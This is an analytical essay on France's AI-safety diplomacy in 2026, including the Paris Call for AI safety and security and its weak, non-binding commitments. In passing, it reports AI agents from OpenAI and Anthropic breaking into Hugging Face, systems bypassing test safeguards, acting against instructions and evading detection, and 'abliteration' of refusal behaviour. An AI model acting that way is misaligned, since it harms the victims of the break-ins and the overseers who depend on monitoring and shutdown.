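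CeSIA contrasted this with what the heads of the leading companies had said within a few days of one another. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested an enforceable treaty that China would also sign. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted "ideally, a minimal baseline" of shared standards. CeSIA concluded that industry and scientists agreed that a binding world framework was needed. This overstates the agreement, since Hassabis had asked for much less, and CeSIA's evidence about scientists was a statement by 145 professors in Germany. Still, the executives' public statements went further than what the diplomats wrote.

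CeSIA partly blamed the United States, whose representative Michael Kratsios said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. CeSIA added that other countries could go ahead anyway, and gave France as an example. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had just announced that it wanted to "work toward global consensus on AI safety".

A year earlier, Bouverot had also wanted a consensus, but on inclusive development. The new aim did not commit France to anything, but it matters because it came about five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

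The G7 then discussed AI at Evian. CeSIA had hoped that the governments would agree to build the capacity for a coordinated slowdown. The Paris Call lists "the G7 Evian AI meeting" among earlier efforts, but attributes no decision to it and does not mention a slowdown. If France had won such a commitment from its partners in June, it would surely have mentioned it there in November.

### Two initiatives in one week of September

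The President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026 as a joint initiative with Norway. Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed it, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. They pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had bypassed test safeguards and entered real systems without permission.

The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". CeSIA has been asking for such thresholds, but the signatories did not define any.

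Germany, Spain, Canada and the Netherlands signed, but France did not. Le Monde Informatique mentioned France's absence from the signatories in the headline of its article *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

Two days later, on 23 September, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had called the session. The Council had discussed AI before but had never heard from the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman came to New York, while Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face took part by video.

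Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that some systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the main dangers and proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

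Altman went furthest, saying that companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Pause IA also puts the burden of proof on the developer before training, but it wants governments to enforce the rule, whereas Altman left open who would judge the evidence. The declaration that OpenAI signed seven weeks later contains nothing as strict.

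In France, Inria, one of INESIA's four members, has a €13.5 million programme for evaluating AI. That is a large sum for an academic field in which CeSIA planned a first-year budget of $338,000, but it is less than 1.5% of what Mistral alone budgeted for research in 2026.

### The Élysée meeting of 9 November

Macron's next step was a meeting at the Élysée on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) described the guests as European practitioners and researchers invited under the label "Global Tech Thinkers".

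The meeting turned out to be larger than that, with about 50 people taking part in Paris and by video. They included Altman, Amodei, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

That evening the presidency published a communiqué on the meeting and, separately, the text that the participants had discussed. The Élysée titled the text *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) in English and *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) in French. The French title uses *sécurité* for both "safety" and "security", and the text covers both.

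The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries as of 9 November: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. The four civil society signatories were Bengio's LawZero, the French institute of international relations (Ifri), Siméon Campos's SaferAI, and AI Safety Connect, represented by Nicolas Miailhe. CeSIA and Pause IA were not on the list.

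By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories. It no longer listed the Tokyo company Sakana AI, though this may be only a clerical error. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Britain's signature is the most significant. In February 2025 it refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, partly because the declaration avoided the harder questions of national security. About 60 signatories accepted that declaration, while nine governments accepted this text, which discusses danger much more.

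Mistral's signature is also surprising, because in February 2026 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had called the warnings of Altman and Amodei mostly distraction tactics. Nine months later, his company signed a text about loss of control alongside theirs. Mensch had not necessarily changed his mind, since Mistral would have looked odd as the one prominent French developer missing from a French president's declaration.

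### Three commitments

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to cover misuse, especially for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also promise to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository.

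On responsibility, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down any model within their control, including during training and internal use.

The remaining commitment is to share information and raise the alarm early. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, to report systemic risks.

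The text has firmer wording on shutdown, which worked in July, than on monitoring and incident reporting, which failed. Developers "commit" to a shutdown mechanism, but they only "recognize the importance" of internal rules requiring real-time monitoring of what models become able to do. On incident reports, the signatories "recognize the value" of better arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". In July OpenAI shut its agents down without trouble once it understood what they were doing, but it had missed earlier warning signs, and Hugging Face learned only days later who had attacked it.

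The wording on independent evaluation is similarly weak. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company can cite either phrase to avoid a proposed test it dislikes.

In one careful paragraph on open-weight models, developers acknowledge the benefits of open development and the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a downloaded model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They do not say what they will do about the risk. The shutdown promise cannot help, because it covers only models the developer controls.

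The Paris Call contains no red lines. The word "pauses" appears once, in brackets, as an example of how a developer might stop a model. No signatory agreed to stop developing more capable models, and the Call sets no level of danger at which they would have to. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal, which the Paris Call cites among its foundations, was firmer on several of these points.

| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
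|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI must remain under human direction and control | Named as a risk to evaluate |
| Testing before release | Mandatory, with access for independent evaluators | No specific duty. Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Capability thresholds | States would meet when models cross them | None |
| Incident reports | Governments to share reports of serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting |
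| New international body | UN members to explore one | Signatories see value in exploring a "cooperation mechanism" |
| Shutting models down | Not mentioned | Developers commit to a mechanism, including during training |
| Red lines or a pause in development | None | None |

### What is binding

No part of the Paris Call is enforceable. It sets no deadline or penalty and assigns no one to check whether signatories comply. Its strongest sentence, on strict compliance with national standards, adds little, because companies already have to obey any standards that are law and have nothing to comply with in a country that has none. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, did not sign.

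Macron wrote on X that "all" participants had made commitments, although the United States took part and did not sign. He also said that they would improve "independent and public" evaluation of the most advanced models, but he left out the qualifications in the text.

CeSIA told the press that the declaration had no means of enforcement, the same complaint it had made about the chakras of New Delhi. It had also recently seen such a promise broken. In that February newsletter it noted that Anthropic, under competitive pressure, had abandoned its pledge never to train or release a model without sufficient safety measures. Anthropic had made that pledge alone, whereas nine other companies signed the Paris Call with it. But its large competitors Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign, so the competitive pressure remains.

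The declaration is less disappointing when measured against CeSIA's own programme. CeSIA wants risk thresholds, evaluation that does not depend on a company's goodwill, compulsory reporting and international coordination. The declaration omits the thresholds but includes the other three in voluntary form. A regulator who later wants to make reporting compulsory could point out that the companies have already accepted the principle.

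Pause IA got much less. Three days before the meeting, Boero had reported that the association would march through Paris on 14 November for a treaty to stop the race. Pause IA had called the march before anyone outside the negotiations could have read the Paris Call, so it was not responding to the text, but nothing in the text would have given it a reason to cancel.

### The summer's incidents as the cause

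If the incidents changed French policy, we would expect officials to say so, the change to come after July, and the new texts to address similar incidents.

In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), Barrot gave the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the reason for the Security Council session. He wrote that models which act outside the limits their designers intended are "une menace bien réelle" (a very real threat), and that it would be naive to think governments had heard of every incident. He also described the victim, Hugging Face, as a Franco-American platform. On 9 November, Macron said that AI poses "real risks to our collective security", "as we have already seen" (translation from Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*).

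The wording of the Paris Call also reflects the events of July. It mentions "AI control incidents" and covers models in training and internal use, which a declaration about products on sale would not need to do. When CeSIA and its partners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, their press release cited cases of delusion and suicide as early signs of greater dangers. A year later, a minister could describe something much closer to those dangers.

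Barrot's account calls for some caution, because ministers like to present policy as a response to events. The incidents explain why AI safety moved from a line in a G7 programme to the Security Council and the Élysée within four months, but not the aim that the G7 presidency announced in February.

Other security worries may have helped. On the day of the meeting, France was also accusing Iran of an October cyberattack that had made refrigerators defrost in about 700 shops. Barrot called it the first large-scale act of cyber sabotage on French soil. The Paris Call mentions cyber risks several times. Officials who think of *sécurité* as defence against attack can easily take seriously an AI system that hacks companies, whatever they think of the risk of extinction.

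### Washington's ban on foreign users

In June 2026 the US government stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), dated 14 June, called for an immediate European summit on AI sovereignty and criticised Europe for relying on American suppliers and hoping for the best.

If this had been the main cause of the change, France would have sought guarantees of access, but the Paris Call contains none. The Paris Call states in its first sentence that advanced AI should be "widely available to all" and does not return to the subject. France's response to dependence is to plan European models, which it began doing before the ban. According to CFG, France, Germany and the European Commission had planned to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026.

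The ban may still have had an indirect effect. A French official who had dismissed talk of dangerous models as marketing could see that Washington was keeping such models from foreigners. But nobody in the French government seems to have cited the ban as a reason for the safety initiatives, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the break-ins a few weeks later.

### France's interest in a diplomatic role

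In 2026 France acted like a government that mainly wants to lead. It used its presidencies of the G7 and the Security Council, and timed the Élysée meeting for the Paris Peace Forum. It also preferred its own text to other countries'. It did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, and seven weeks later it published a declaration named after Paris. All five countries that signed the declaration with France on the first day had already signed the appeal.

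The format was also familiar. In November 2018 Macron had launched another "Paris Call", on trust and security in cyberspace, which companies also signed.

A less flattering explanation for France's absence in September is that it disliked mandatory testing before release. It had opposed something similar in the negotiations on the AI Act, and the Paris Call is softer on that point. The two explanations are compatible, and the public record is not enough to decide between them. In the Élysée's favour, companies signed its version, which they had not done with the earlier one.

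People around the government had been considering how middle-sized countries could gain influence over frontier AI. In the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), its policy director Adrien Abécassis and his deputy Yann Bonnet backed a plan by Bengio and others for such countries to develop advanced models together. They warned that countries without cutting-edge models would have to choose between "dependence and weakness". Canada, Norway, the Netherlands and Japan, which all signed the Paris Call, are the kind of countries they had in mind.

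But France wanted a leading role just as much in February 2025, when it sidelined safety in pursuit of one. Ambition explains why France hosted these meetings and put its name on the result, but not why loss of control was on the agenda this time.

### The campaigners' earlier work

If the campaigners had influence, the evidence could include meetings with the officials who prepared these events, government texts that reuse the campaigners' phrases, or an official who credits them.

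The timing suggests that CeSIA could have influenced the French position. At the end of 2025 it told donors that it wanted France to champion red lines during its G7 presidency, and by February 2026 France was talking about a consensus on AI safety in that role. Of the other explanations, only diplomatic ambition fits so early a date. But when CeSIA reported the announcement in its newsletter, it did not claim any part in it, although it usually publicises its achievements. Bengio's scientific report, Britain's complaint about the 2025 declaration and the wishes of other G7 members could each have led France to use the same phrase.

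Where the Paris Call's wording resembles earlier texts, the source is mostly someone other than the French campaigners. The distinctive phrase of the Global Call for AI Red Lines is "international red lines to prevent unacceptable AI risks", and the Paris Call uses neither "red lines" nor "unacceptable". It does include independent evaluation and incident reports, but by 2026 these were widespread ideas, found in the Norwegian and Finnish appeal and in the companies' own proposals. If any wording passed from the Security Council to the Paris Call, it came from Bengio, a Canadian scientist, and Altman, an American chief executive. In New York, Bengio had asked for a common definition of incidents, and Altman for rapid systems to report and classify them. The Paris signatories write of "rapid alert systems" and of aligning on "incident classification".

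SaferAI is a better match than CeSIA. It signed the declaration and specialises in how companies manage risk, and "risk management" appears three times in the text, including in the first commitment. But that phrase, too, is standard, and appears in the EU's Code of Practice among other places. Somebody with technical knowledge certainly helped with the text, since a diplomat is unlikely to have introduced the term "abliteration", but that person could as easily have come from Hugging Face.

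The names on the declaration are the firmest evidence. SaferAI grew out of the same circle as CeSIA. Miailhe had signed both the fourteen specialists' reply on the AI Act and the Global Call, and CeSIA held its workshop on red lines in New Delhi during a day of events organised by AI Safety Connect. In February 2025 people like these were holding talks in hotels around Paris, so it was a real change in standing when heads of government published their names under a joint declaration in November 2026. This shows that the Élysée welcomed their support, but not that it followed their advice, and the declaration was open to anyone else to endorse.

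CeSIA had its own links to the organisers' circle, having worked with the Paris Peace Forum in May on a questionnaire for research funders. It is unclear whether the Élysée invited CeSIA to sign, or whether CeSIA refused a text it found too weak. No minister or presidential adviser seems to have credited CeSIA or Pause IA in public. This is weak evidence that they had no influence, because officials rarely name the people who persuaded them and much of that persuasion happens in unrecorded conversations.

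The behaviour of other countries is evidence against French campaigners having had a large effect. Twenty governments signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal before France had signed anything comparable, and most of them have no equivalent of CeSIA or Pause IA that is known for moving national policy. Something that influenced Norway, Kenya and Singapore in the same weeks is more likely to explain French policy than a cause peculiar to France. CeSIA's workshop in New Delhi is weak evidence that it influenced governments abroad. Officials from Singapore, Denmark, Canada and the EU came, and leaders from all four signed, but governments send people to a workshop on unacceptable AI risks when they are already interested. CeSIA also does not list Norway or Finland, which launched the appeal, among the participants.

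The campaigners may have contributed by doing preparatory work. When ministers suddenly needed to know what an AI incident register or an outside evaluation would involve, people in Paris had already spent two years on the question. Their contribution would hardly be visible in a short declaration, but it would show in the details of what INESIA tests or what French negotiators propose next.

### Investment and sovereignty

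The rest of French AI policy went on as before. The Paris Call opens by describing AI as an unprecedented driver of progress, and gives its purpose as laying the foundations for "safe adoption". A week later, La Lettre's *Sommet Adopt AI* (2026) reported on preparations for another summit under Macron's patronage. At a private dinner before the summit, start-up heads would be able to pitch their businesses to 40 senior military and civilian figures.

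On 2 December, 23 days after the safety meeting, the presidency announced EFAI, a public-private initiative to advance European research in "sovereign" AI. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) also lists news of a summit of "Tech Creators" and a second Paris call, this one for European technological and industrial leadership.

EFAI appears to be the European Frontier AI Initiative that CFG had expected early in the year. CFG supported the plan because it hoped for more reliable models, and such research could be useful to people worried about loss of control. But the initiative would also add another well-funded developer to the race, which is what Pause IA most wants to avoid. In 2024 the Commission de l'IA had recommended nearly this combination, with heavy investment and a world organisation that sets binding standards. Two and a half years later, France has done more about the investment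 than about the organisation.

France's G7 presidency ends this month, and the next steps on AI safety will mostly take place elsewhere. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants states to create a world framework for AI safety within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). Britain intends to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Switzerland will host the next AI summit that year and has said it wants to return to governance.
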